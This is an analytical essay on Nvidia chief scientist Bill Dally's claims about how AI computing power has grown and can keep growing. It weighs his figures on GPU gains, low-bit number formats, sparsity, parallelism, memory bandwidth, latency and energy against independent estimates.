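# Bill Dally on how long AI computing power can keep growing

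## Dally's claim that hardware sets the pace of AI

Bill Dally is the chief scientist of Nvidia, whose processors train and run most large AI models. In lectures and panels he has argued that computing hardware set off the current era of AI and has limited its speed ever since, and he expects the hardware to keep improving. At his lecture at the National University of Singapore (NUS) on 20 May 2026, an audience member doubted that the next ten years could bring as much growth as the last ten. Dally replied that "some of the easy things have been mined" and the next steps will be harder, but that there is "still room for a bunch of doublings" (lecture transcript, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). He expects less and less of this growth to come from better manufacturing. According to NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series*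 (2026), he said Nvidia sees "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself" and gets more of its gains from chip design.

Dally has spent most of his career making many processors work together. At MIT from 1986 to 1997, he and his team built two experimental parallel computers, the J-Machine and the M-Machine, and at Stanford his group developed network designs that most large parallel computers now use, according to the Hertz Foundation's *William Dally, PhD*. Caltech's *Alumnus Profile* traces GPU computing back to his Stanford work on stream processing, which organises a program so that it does a lot of arithmetic each time it accesses memory. He joined Nvidia in January 2009.

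Dally's interest in AI dates from a breakfast in 2010, when Andrew Ng, a Stanford colleague then working at Google, told him about a neural network that was learning to find cats on the internet. It ran on 16,000 CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers. In 2011 Dally and Bryan Catanzaro repeated the experiment at Nvidia on 48 GPUs. The result convinced him that Nvidia should design its chips for this work, he recalled on a November 2025 panel transcribed by The Singju Post. Published figures show a similar gap. The Register (2013) reported that Google's system spread its 16,000 processor cores over 1,000 machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) described a GPU system that could train a network of a billion parameters on 3 machines in a couple of days. Catanzaro and Ng co-wrote that paper without Dally.

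Dally's employer, Nvidia, sells the hardware whose future he forecasts. He leads a research organisation of more than 300 people and helps shape the company's long-term technology strategy, according to Applied Materials' *Bill Dally*, so he knows things about coming products that outsiders don't, some of which he declined to discuss in Singapore. He also has an obvious reason to emphasise the role of GPUs in AI, since Nvidia credited his work and that of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, with "sparking the big bang of AI" when the two received an engineering prize in 2025. His numbers may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check them against people who don't sell chips.

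### The basic terms

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many calculations at once. Engineers built it to draw images, which requires doing the same arithmetic for millions of pixels, and neural networks need a similar kind of arithmetic. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Large models have billions of them, and some have trillions.

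Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps a very large number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Inference is running the trained network to produce answers. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the usual design each token it writes requires another pass through the network.

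Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It depends on process technology, the manufacturing method that sets how small and efficient the transistors and wires are. For decades, chip designers could count on the next process to make their products better. Dally calls Moore's law "largely dead" and credits process technology with only a factor of about 3 in the total gain in Nvidia's GPUs since 2012.

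### Fuel, air and a spark

His causal argument starts from AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned much of the field towards deep learning. AlexNet used methods that existed in the 1980s. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, and its makers trained it with gradient descent and backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Large collections of labelled images arrived later, Pascal in 2005 and ImageNet by 2008 or 2009.

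Dally compares the algorithms and the data to fuel and air that were waiting for a spark. The spark was enough computing power to train a large network on a large dataset in a reasonable time, which two Nvidia GPUs provided for AlexNet. Dally remembers the training run as taking about two weeks, but *TensorFlow* (2016), a paper on Google's machine-learning software, gives six days. He then makes the stronger claim that all progress since has been "gated by how fast a GPU is" and by how many GPUs engineers can connect.

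Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, said on the November 2025 panel that the missing piece was instead data. She said she reached that conclusion around 2006 and 2007, after trying every algorithm she could find, including neural networks. Her team then spent three years building a set of 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group produced AlexNet, said it took forty years to get from the tiny language model he trained in 1984 to the present because "we didn't have the compute and we didn't have the data".

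The dates Dally gives fit Hinton's account better than his own. Through the 1980s and 1990s researchers lacked large datasets as well as fast processors, so even with a much faster chip in 1995 they would have had few labelled images to train on. Computing was the only missing ingredient for perhaps three years, between ImageNet and AlexNet. The GPU came last, so "spark" is a fair word for it, but the last ingredient is not necessarily the most important. Dally himself was more even-handed in his statement for the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, which he shared with Li, Hinton and four others. He wrote that modern AI rests on "algorithms, data, and hardware". The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Modern machine learning innovators win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* lists the same three as the pillars the prize honoured.

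The claim about the years since 2012 is harder to settle, and a strict version of it is probably false. Dally told the Singapore audience that "a lot of the efficiency gain is coming from better models", which reach the same accuracy with fewer operations. If so, researchers have also advanced the field by using new ideas on existing hardware.

But hardware also influences which ideas succeed. One questioner raised the "hardware lottery", the idea that an algorithm can win because it suits the machines everyone owns rather than because it is the best idea. Dally called this "a very good thing" from Nvidia's point of view, and when asked whether there was a way to break it, he replied, "Why would we want to?" He was probably half joking. Still, the hardware lottery means that GPUs influence the direction of research as well as limiting its speed, and that some of the progress credited to "better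 models" comes from how well they fit the chip.

### Ten million as 5,000 times 2,000

Dally also makes the argument as a sum. Between AlexNet in 2012 and a GPT model of about 2024, the training compute of a leading model rose about 10 million times. Over roughly the same years, one Nvidia GPU improved about 5,000 times. His chart starts with the Kepler generation of 2012, at about 4 teraflops (4 trillion operations a second), so the Blackwell generation at the other end reaches about 20,000. Progress was slow at first. Maxwell, the next generation after Kepler, managed about 6 teraflops, a figure that *TensorFlow* confirms for Nvidia's Titan X card; Dally's "petaflops" in the lecture was a slip of the tongue. The rest of the 10 million has to come from somewhere else:

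10,000,000 = 5,000 × 2,000

The factor of 2,000 comes from running many GPUs in parallel. The whole increase is about 23 doublings, 12 from better GPUs and 11 from more GPUs.

Training one model on thousands of GPUs requires dividing the work among them. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the training examples. After every batch, the GPUs exchange their weight updates, so that each copy learns from all the examples and the copies stay identical. Data parallelism scales only up to a point, and it can't be used alone for a model too large to fit on one GPU.

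Tensor parallelism therefore splits the model itself by cutting up its matrices, the large tables of weights by which each layer multiplies its input. In Dally's example, engineers slice a matrix into four bands and put each band on its own GPU. Each GPU does a quarter of the multiplication, and a final step combines the four partial results.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers among GPUs. One GPU computes the first few layers and passes its results to a second GPU, which computes the next few. While the second GPU processes one group of examples, the first can start on another.

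When engineers combine the three methods, the numbers of GPUs multiply. If they split each matrix across 8 GPUs, divide the layers into 16 stages, and run 128 copies of the whole arrangement, they need 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Dally says a training run typically uses thousands of GPUs and a single inference run uses tens, and that Nvidia's customers now connect tens or even hundreds of thousands in one network. The GPUs have to keep exchanging results, and the resulting delays and energy use are a further limit.

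### Checking the sum

Dally's figure of 10 million is, if anything, too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and training GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 45 million times as many. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5.0 × 10²⁶, about a billion times AlexNet's total. Dally adds that the latest models need roughly ten times more compute than his chart shows, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about a hundred times more than the chart shows.

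The 5,000 is shakier, at least as a figure for training. Gill (2025), in *The “Secret Sauce” of Silicon Valley*, reported that Dally, in a May 2025 keynote, put the improvement of one GPU at 1,000 times in a decade for inference. He then used parallelism to get from there to the same 10 million for training. With 1,000 in place of 5,000, the other factor has to be 10,000. The 5,000 also counts Blackwell as one GPU, although it consists of two large chips side by side, and Dally said that the figure is "really 2,500" for that reason.

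Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs to train its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024. Epoch AI puts that model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 81 million times AlexNet's. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, so the number of GPUs grew 8,192 times and each GPU did about 10,000 times as much work. A GPU can do more work by running faster or for longer. If Meta's run lasted 60 days, compared with six for AlexNet, the longer run accounts for a factor of 10 and the faster GPU for only about 1,000.

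Dally's calculation leaves out the length of the training run, which is a significant omission. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018, the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53, and the speed of each chip by 1.41, so faster chips contributed the least. But Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that limit around 2027 on current trends.

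So better GPUs probably account for less of the growth than Dally's nearly even split suggests, and buying more GPUs and running them for longer account for more. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending. If AI is "gated by hardware", then it is largely gated by how much companies will pay for hardware. Companies are still paying for more of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

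This matters for Dally's answer to the doubter in Singapore, that "if we can keep doubling our performance every GPU generation, we'll still get there." He names eight generations from Kepler to Blackwell, and a 5,000-fold gain over the seven steps between them is about 3.4 times per step, so doubling would be a clear slowdown. Seven doublings would multiply performance by 128. Another 10-million-fold increase would then need almost 80,000 times as many GPUs, if training runs stayed the same length. Meta's run used 16,384 GPUs, so a run that much larger would need more than a billion GPUs to train one model.

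## Gains from a single GPU: where they came from and what remains

Whether Nvidia can keep doubling the performance of its GPUs depends on where past gains came from, because engineers can use some of those sources only once. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, Dally (2023) broke down a 1,000-fold gain in inference performance from the Kepler generation to Hopper. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture in Singapore, he did the same for the 5,000-fold gain from Kepler to Blackwell, but gave no figure for complex instructions. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) attributes a factor of 12.5 in that 5,000-fold gain to these instructions.

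| Source of the gain | 2023 account, to Hopper | 2026 account, to Blackwell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16 | 32 | × 2 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | none |
| Process technology | 2.5 | 3 | × 1.2 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | none |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2 | × 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | × 4.8 |

Most of the increase from 1,000 to roughly 5,000 therefore came from using numbers with fewer bits and adding more silicon, each of which contributed a factor of 2. The extra silicon is Blackwell's second chip, or die, which, like the first, is as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Dally admitted that in adding the second die, "we kind of cheated a little bit".

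### Fewer bits per number

Nvidia designed Kepler for graphics and scientific computing, which need precise numbers, so neural networks on Kepler ran in 32-bit floating point. A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, and Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4.

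The saving comes mainly from multiplication. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 small products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes only 16. Halving the bits cuts the work to a quarter. The energy figures that Dally takes from the engineer Mark Horowitz closely match this pattern. An 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 32-bit one uses 3.1, about 16 times as much for four times the bits.

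By that rule, three halvings should save a factor of 64, twice what Dally claims. But Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that halving the bits usually only doubles a chip's speed, which would make three halvings worth a factor of 8. The table's attribution is rough, and I wouldn't rely on the exact split.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, relies on two techniques to make better use of them.

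Optimal clipping chooses the range that the 16 values cover. In Dally's example, a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all of them are close to zero. If engineers spread 16 values evenly over the whole range, the gaps are about 0.11 wide. If they cover only −0.2 to 0.2, the gaps shrink to about 0.03, but every weight outside that range has to be stored as −0.2 or 0.2. The expected squared error for a clipping point *s* and *B* bits is

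J(s) = (4⁻ᴮ / 3) · s² · P(|x| < s) + ∫ₛ^∞ (x − s)² f(x) dx

where *f* is the distribution of the weights' magnitudes. The part before the plus sign is the rounding error, which grows as the range widens. The integral is the error from cutting off large weights, which grows as the range narrows. Engineers choose the *s* that makes the total smallest. They can do this in advance for weights, but activations, the numbers that pass between layers, change with every input. For those Dally uses an iterative formula that gets close in a couple of steps. He says clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

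Vector scaling gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor. Engineers used to pick one scale factor for a whole layer, so a few large weights forced coarser rounding on all the others. NVFP4 has a separate 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers. This adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits, and Dally estimates that the finer scaling is worth about one bit of accuracy.

### More arithmetic per instruction

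Before a GPU does arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. In the 45-nanometre process that Dally uses for comparison, this takes about 30 picojoules, while a multiply-add takes 1.5. A GPU that issues one instruction per multiply-add therefore spends about 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic.

Nvidia solved this by putting more arithmetic into each instruction. Maxwell's dot-product instruction did four multiply-adds for 6 picojoules. In 2017 Volta added an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiply-adds and 110 picojoules. The 30-picojoule overhead is now spread over all 64, so the total energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2. That is a factor of 14, close to Dally's 12.5. Nvidia's marketing department named the hardware for these instructions Tensor Cores.

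### Skipping zeros

Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that removing them barely changes the output. Dally and his student Song Han published this result in 2015, and Dally then spent four or five years trying to build hardware that could benefit from it. This was hard because GPUs are efficient only when their calculations follow a regular pattern. When the zeros are scattered at random, the chip wastes energy finding and sorting the remaining numbers.

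Structured sparsity halves the number of multiplications while keeping them in a regular order. After training a network normally, engineers set at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, choosing those nearest zero, and then train the network further so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores only the non-zero weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching activations. Nvidia's GPUs have supported this since the Ampere generation of 2020.

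### Which gains can repeat

Complex instructions can provide little further gain. Dally puts instruction overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would gain a factor of at most 1.11, or 1.12 if the 11% is a share of total energy rather than of the arithmetic alone.

Process technology can still improve, but slowly. Dally says the spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of 3 between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre processes, although their names suggest a factor of 7. A factor of 3 in twelve years is about 10% a year, which would give a factor of 2.5 over the next ten years if it continued. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) shows, with data up to 2025, that transistor counts are falling behind Moore's law. Its graph covers CPUs rather than GPUs, but both depend on the same kind of manufacturing progress.

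Nvidia could also put more dies in each GPU. That makes the GPU faster in the sense that two GPUs are faster than one, and the customer pays for the extra silicon and electricity.

Dally places most of his hopes in the remaining two sources, number representation and sparsity. Asked in Singapore what comes after NVFP4, he said that some of the answer was in unannounced products but that "you can go quite a bit less than four bits". Ordinary formats allow only two more halvings, to two bits and then one. He added that one bit isn't the limit, because arithmetic coding can store symbols in less than one bit each. It gives common symbols very short codes. If 95% of the symbols are zeros, the average can fall to about 0.29 bits. But this mainly saves storage and data movement, since a conventional multiplier still needs the decoded numbers.

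Dally also proposes logarithmic numbers, which store only a sign and an exponent that can be a fraction. With two fractional bits, each value is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, times the one before. The worst rounding error in Dally's four-bit example is then 9% everywhere on the scale, compared with 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, as on a slide rule.

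Adding two logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them to ordinary numbers and back. Dally's solution is to sort the products by the fractional part of their exponents, add up each group separately, and convert only the group totals. In a sum of 100,000 products, the conversions then add almost no work. But he concedes that the format hasn't caught on because floating point is almost as good. Going from 13% to 9% is worth about half a bit. Saving resources on multiplication also matters less at four bits, where multiplication already uses few.

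In *Wide Horizons*, Merritt quotes Dally as saying in 2023 that "We're not done with sparsity" and calling for sparser weights and for sparsity in activations. Computer Weekly (2026) later reported his warning that higher levels of sparsity disrupt the regular patterns that GPUs rely on and require more control and data routing.

An Nvidia research chip gives some idea of how much more efficient GPUs could become. According to Dally, it reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt with four-bit numbers, half of them zeros, while the H100, a Hopper GPU, reached 9 with eight-bit numbers. But the test chip measured only 0.153 square millimetres and ran at a very low voltage, which saves energy but reduces speed. Blackwell now uses four-bit numbers too, so Nvidia has already made part of that tenfold improvement.

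### Huang's Law and its critics

The thousandfold gain in ten years is known as Huang's Law, after Nvidia's chief executive. Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang's Law*, credits the name to IEEE Spectrum and reports that Dally expects the trend to continue even as gains from Moore's law diminish.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT object that Nvidia's comparison of single-GPU performance over time mixes different kinds of arithmetic. The version Nvidia presented in 2024 starts with a 2016 GPU doing 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second and ends with Blackwell doing 20,000 trillion four-bit operations a second with sparsity, which implies growth of 138% a year. They fitted trends to 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and found that 16-bit performance grew 62% a year, or 73% with sparsity. Over ten years, growth of 138% a year multiplies performance by about 5,800, while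 62% multiplies it by about 127.

Even 62% may be too high as a forecast. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the MIT researchers used 32-bit performance for the earlier years. Their trend therefore includes the switch to 16 bits, as well as the arrival of Tensor Cores.

Dally's accounts contain a partial answer. He names number representation as the largest source of the gain, so he isn't presenting it as faster arithmetic of the same kind. If a model gives equally good answers with four-bit numbers, its owner gets the full benefit. I think this justifies the 5,000 figure as a description of past gains, at least for inference, but not as a guide to future ones, because Nvidia can't go from 32 bits to 4 again. The factor of 2 for sparsity is harder to defend, since it applies only to models whose weights fit the two-of-four pattern.

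Another objection is that newer GPUs use much more power. The top Nvidia datacenter GPU drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the H100 drew 700. Dally accounted for this in his 2024 slides, which listed a 5,000-fold gain in performance but only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency. The remaining factor of 4 came from using more power per GPU.

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) takes the most pessimistic view. Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on low-precision arithmetic, argues that GPUs peaked in performance per cost around 2018 and that everything since has been a one-off feature: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, faster memory, 8-bit numbers, and 4-bit numbers. He expects any new format that saves memory to compute less efficiently, and any that computes more efficiently to use more memory. His list overlaps heavily with Dally's table,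 but the two disagree about whether Nvidia's engineers will find anything to add to it.

Dan Fu of Together AI, an AI cloud company, replied that much of the existing hardware sits idle. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument, leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. Full use would make training five times faster, though no real program achieves it. Dally describes a gain of this kind, in which Nvidia's programmers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on standard benchmarks in six months without changing the hardware. Using the idle capacity would let performance keep growing for a while, but only until that capacity is used up, and it doesn't refute Dettmers's argument about the hardware itself.

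### How far "a bunch of doublings" would go

The doubter in Singapore had much the same worry, particularly about number representation. Dally answered that with a doubling every generation "we'll still get there", but it isn't clear what he meant by "there".

Dally may have meant another 5,000-fold gain from the single GPU or another 10-million-fold gain overall. Nvidia introduced Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, so performance that doubles each generation would double about every two years, or grow 32-fold in ten years. At that rate, another 5,000-fold gain would take about 25 years. The table shows how much parallelism and longer training runs would have to contribute to another 10-million-fold gain at several single-GPU growth rates. By Dally's account, parallelism contributed a factor of 2,000 to the past gain.

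| Growth of a single GPU | Gain in ten years | Factor still needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 32 | 312,500 |
| MIT's 16-bit trend | about 127 | about 79,000 |
| 3.5 times every two years | about 525 | about 19,000 |
| Doubling every year | 1,024 | about 9,800 |

The 3.5 comes from Rubin, Blackwell's successor, which Nvidia launched in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reported 50 petaflops of four-bit inference against Blackwell's 10, a fivefold gain. However, Nvidia labels the 50 as a sparse figure, while the 10 excludes sparsity. The gain is 2.5 times with sparsity on both sides (50 to 20) and 3.5 times without it (35 to 10).

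At 16 bits the gain is smaller, a factor of about 1.6. Rubin does 4 petaflops without sparsity, and Blackwell should do about 2.5 if doubling the bits halves the speed. The gain roughly matches the growth in transistors, which Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* puts at 62% over the latest Blackwell chip.

Rubin more than doubles four-bit performance without using fewer bits, which counts against Dettmers's claim that the last big improvement has already happened. Some of the gain comes from extending old ideas. Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* describes Tensor Cores that process twice as much data per clock cycle. Rubin also adds the activation sparsity that Dally called for in 2023, but it is weak evidence for his forecasting because Nvidia had already announced Rubin when he spoke in Singapore.

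Dally had given a more modest forecast on 13 November 2024, at a National Academies workshop on the electricity use of data centers. On his closing slide, he predicted a further 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number representation and data movement, and a gain of 10 to 100 times from more efficient, specialised models. The 10-fold hardware gain amounts to 3.3 doublings, and he gave no date for it. Because it is a gain in efficiency, performance could rise further if each GPU keeps drawing more power. Still, it is his most specific estimate of what remains, and it is far smaller than another 5,000-fold gain.

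### Using AI to design the chips

Shorter generations would help if each still brought a doubling, and Nvidia already uses AI to speed up parts of chip design. Whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits that make up a chip. According to Computer Weekly, Dally said at Nvidia's 2026 GTC conference that this used to take eight people about ten months. NVCell, a program based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), now does the job and produces better designs than people did.

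NVCell saves the work of eight people for ten months, which is under seven person-years. In Singapore, Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, so NVCell saves about 0.2% of that effort. Nvidia also trained a language model called ChipNeMo on its internal design documents. ChipNeMo saves time by answering junior engineers' questions, summarising bug reports and sending them to the right designers, but it doesn't design chips.

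In *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026), Nvidia's Tim Costa says AI helps engineers explore far more design alternatives, which might lead to new sources of performance as well as faster schedules. Dally imagines a master agent directing specialised agents that negotiate an architecture among themselves, much as human engineers do in meetings. He would love to say "Design me a new GPU", go skiing for a couple of days and return to a finished design, but he admits this is a long way off.

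## Memory, communication and power as limits

A GPU that does twice as much arithmetic doesn't necessarily answer a user any faster. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study from Nvidia Research, estimates that a chip writing text for very few users keeps its matrix-multiplication hardware busy at most 1% of the time. The chip spends most of its time waiting for data from its memory or other GPUs. Dally therefore plans to speed up answers mainly by moving data faster and over shorter distances.

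### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. Prefill therefore needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth, which is how much data per second a chip can read from its memory.

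In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token is part of the input for the next. For every new token, the GPUs must read all the active weights again (some models use only part of their weights for each token), and with a single user they use each weight for only one multiplication. The speed of decode therefore depends on memory bandwidth and on latency, the delay before data arrives.

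Operators reduce this problem by batching, which means running decode for many users at once so that the GPU reads each weight once for all of them. But the GPU must read each user's KV cache separately. This cache stores intermediate results for the text so far and grows with the text, so batching helps less with long documents.

Larger batches also make each user wait longer. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally showed this trade-off on a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It plotted tokens per second per GPU, which roughly determines how many tokens a dollar buys, against tokens per second per user. Operators who want the fastest answers have to shrink the batch, in the extreme case to one user, and the last gains in speed greatly increase the cost per token. In *LIMINAL*'s model of Llama 3 70B with short texts, reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913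 tokens per second raises total output per watt almost 30-fold.

Dally said that with large batches, more arithmetic is enough to raise output per GPU. Raising the speed for each user is "a lot harder" because it takes both more memory bandwidth and lower latency. He put Blackwell's speed at about 250 tokens per second per user.

Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Nvidia's 64-bit arithmetic became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while its memory bandwidth became only 17 times greater. The gap is much wider for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Rubin widens that gap further, with 3.5 times Blackwell's four-bit arithmetic speed without sparsity but only 2.4 times its bandwidth. Tom's Hardware reported a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per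 second at Rubin's launch in January 2026, but Nvidia now lists 19.2.

### How fast one rack could answer

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, stored in NVFP4 at 4.5 bits each:

100 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 = 56 GB

Nvidia's specification for the GB200 NVL72 rack, which contains 72 Blackwell GPUs, lists 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 8 per GPU. In Singapore, Dally put the bandwidth per GPU at 10 terabytes per second and called the memory HBM4, but he probably misspoke. His 2024 slides list 8 terabytes per second for HBM3e, an earlier type of memory, and 10 terabytes per second for the link between the GPU's two dies.

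If the weights are spread evenly over the 72 GPUs, reading all of them takes 56 GB ÷ 576 TB/s, or about 0.1 milliseconds. This limits the rack to about 10,000 tokens per second for one user, before counting the time for communication or reading the KV cache.

At 250 tokens per second, a token takes 4 milliseconds, 40 times as long. Differences in the model and in how many GPUs serve each user may explain part of the gap. But Dally said at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026 that when engineers optimise for latency, "the bulk of the delay is communication", as Computer Weekly reported.

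The GPUs have to communicate because each layer's matrices are split across them. They must combine their partial results before continuing, usually twice per layer, so a 100-layer model needs about 200 exchanges per token. At 20,000 tokens per second, the rack has 50 microseconds for each token and half a microsecond for each layer. In that time it has to read the layer's weights, do the arithmetic and complete both exchanges.

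The table shows the tokens per second for one user in this example, if reading and communication don't overlap. The two exchange times come from *LIMINAL*, which found substantial gains from reducing the exchange time below 2.5 microseconds and modelled times as short as 0.2 microseconds.

| Memory bandwidth of the rack | No communication | 2.5 µs per exchange | 0.2 µs per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
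| Blackwell, 576 TB/s | 10,200 | 1,700 | 7,300 |
| Rubin, 1,400 TB/s | 24,900 | 1,900 | 12,500 |
| Ten times Blackwell, 5,760 TB/s | 102,400 | 2,000 | 20,100 |

Ten times the bandwidth makes the rack less than 20% faster when exchanges are slow, but almost three times as fast when they are quick. Nvidia would have to improve both bandwidth and exchange speed to reach 20,000.

### Dally's plan for lower latency

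Dally presented such a plan at GTC, in a conversation with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He said he could see Nvidia running "relatively big models" at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second, which is 40 to 80 times the Blackwell figure he gave in Singapore.

Dally proposed static scheduling for communication within the chip. In an ordinary on-chip network, small routers set the order of data as it arrives, and the rest waits in a queue. With static scheduling, software plans every transfer in advance, so nothing has to queue. He put the trip from one corner of the chip to the other at about 30 nanoseconds.

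Dally would send signals between chips at 200 gigabits per second instead of 400. Faster signals are harder to read, so the receiver needs digital signal processing and error correction, which both add delay. Blackwell racks already signal at 200, so Nvidia would give up the next doubling of bandwidth in return for lower latency. He also wants to cut the delay in each router to below 50 nanoseconds.

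These figures make an exchange time of 0.2 microseconds (200 nanoseconds) plausible. Crossing the sending chip, one router and the receiving chip takes 30 + 50 + 30 = 110 nanoseconds. That leaves 90 nanoseconds for the cables, which take about 5 nanoseconds per metre, and for the circuits at each end. One trip through the router can be enough, because Nvidia's switches can already add up the partial results.

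Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, also prioritise low latency over high bandwidth for decode. The GPUs exchange small messages very often, so reducing the delay helps more than adding bandwidth. They suggest network layouts with fewer steps between chips, even if that reduces bandwidth.

Dally called the goal "the speed of light", but most of the delay has other causes. Light would cross a large chip in about 0.2 nanoseconds, compared with his figure of 30. Signals travel through on-chip wires much more slowly than light, but Nvidia's engineers control the queues, error correction and signalling speed. In Singapore, Dally also treated the ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic as a design decision. A chip with enough arithmetic capacity for prefill will leave much of it idle in decode. Many operators now run the two phases on different servers.

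His target is less certain than his reasoning about latency. Two months after GTC, he told the Singapore audience that Nvidia's aspiration was 2,500 or 5,000 tokens per second, a quarter of the earlier range. *LIMINAL* estimates that near-future hardware, including stacked memory, can sustain only 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of context, and that reaching 10,000 will take better algorithms as well. The table above leaves out the KV cache, which is large at that context length. On these numbers, 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second is plausible for short texts and models with few active parameters, but the Singapore range is a safer guide to what most users might get.

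### The energy cost of distance

Moving data also uses far more energy than calculating with it, and Dally's advice at GTC was "Don't move the data". He said that an NVFP4 multiply-add takes 10 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), while fetching the data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, the arithmetic for one token would take about 0.001 joules and reading the weights about 1 joule.

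Batching changes this ratio. If 1,000 users share each reading of the weights, each user's share of the reading takes only about as much energy as the arithmetic. The effect of reuse helps to explain why experts seem to disagree about where the energy goes. In Singapore, Dally showed a breakdown for a research chip that spent most of its energy on arithmetic. Vivienne Sze of MIT said that data movement dominates AI's energy use, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop where Dally also spoke. Nvidia's engineers had organised the research chip's work to reuse numbers many times, whereas decode for a single user involves almost no reuse of the weights.

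Dally's rule of thumb is that each step outward in memory takes ten times more energy. His 2023 slides, *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, give 5 picojoules for reading a word from a small memory next to the arithmetic units, 50 from a large memory spread across the chip, and 640 from DRAM outside the chip. The large on-chip memory is made of the same small banks, so reading a bank still takes only 5 picojoules. The other 45 go into sending the address to the bank and bringing the data back.

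Sending one bit a millimetre across a chip takes about 100 femtojoules, while an addition takes about 1 femtojoule per bit. An addition therefore takes the same energy as moving its data 10 micrometres. Moving the data 28 millimetres, the width of a large chip, takes the energy of 2,800 additions.

Dally argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022 that theories of computation should take distance into account. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem, and they count all memory accesses the same. Dally wrote in his slides, "Don't minimize big-O ops, minimize cost", where big-O is the usual notation for that growth. By his figures, reading nearby memory 100 times uses 500 picojoules, less than reading external DRAM once.

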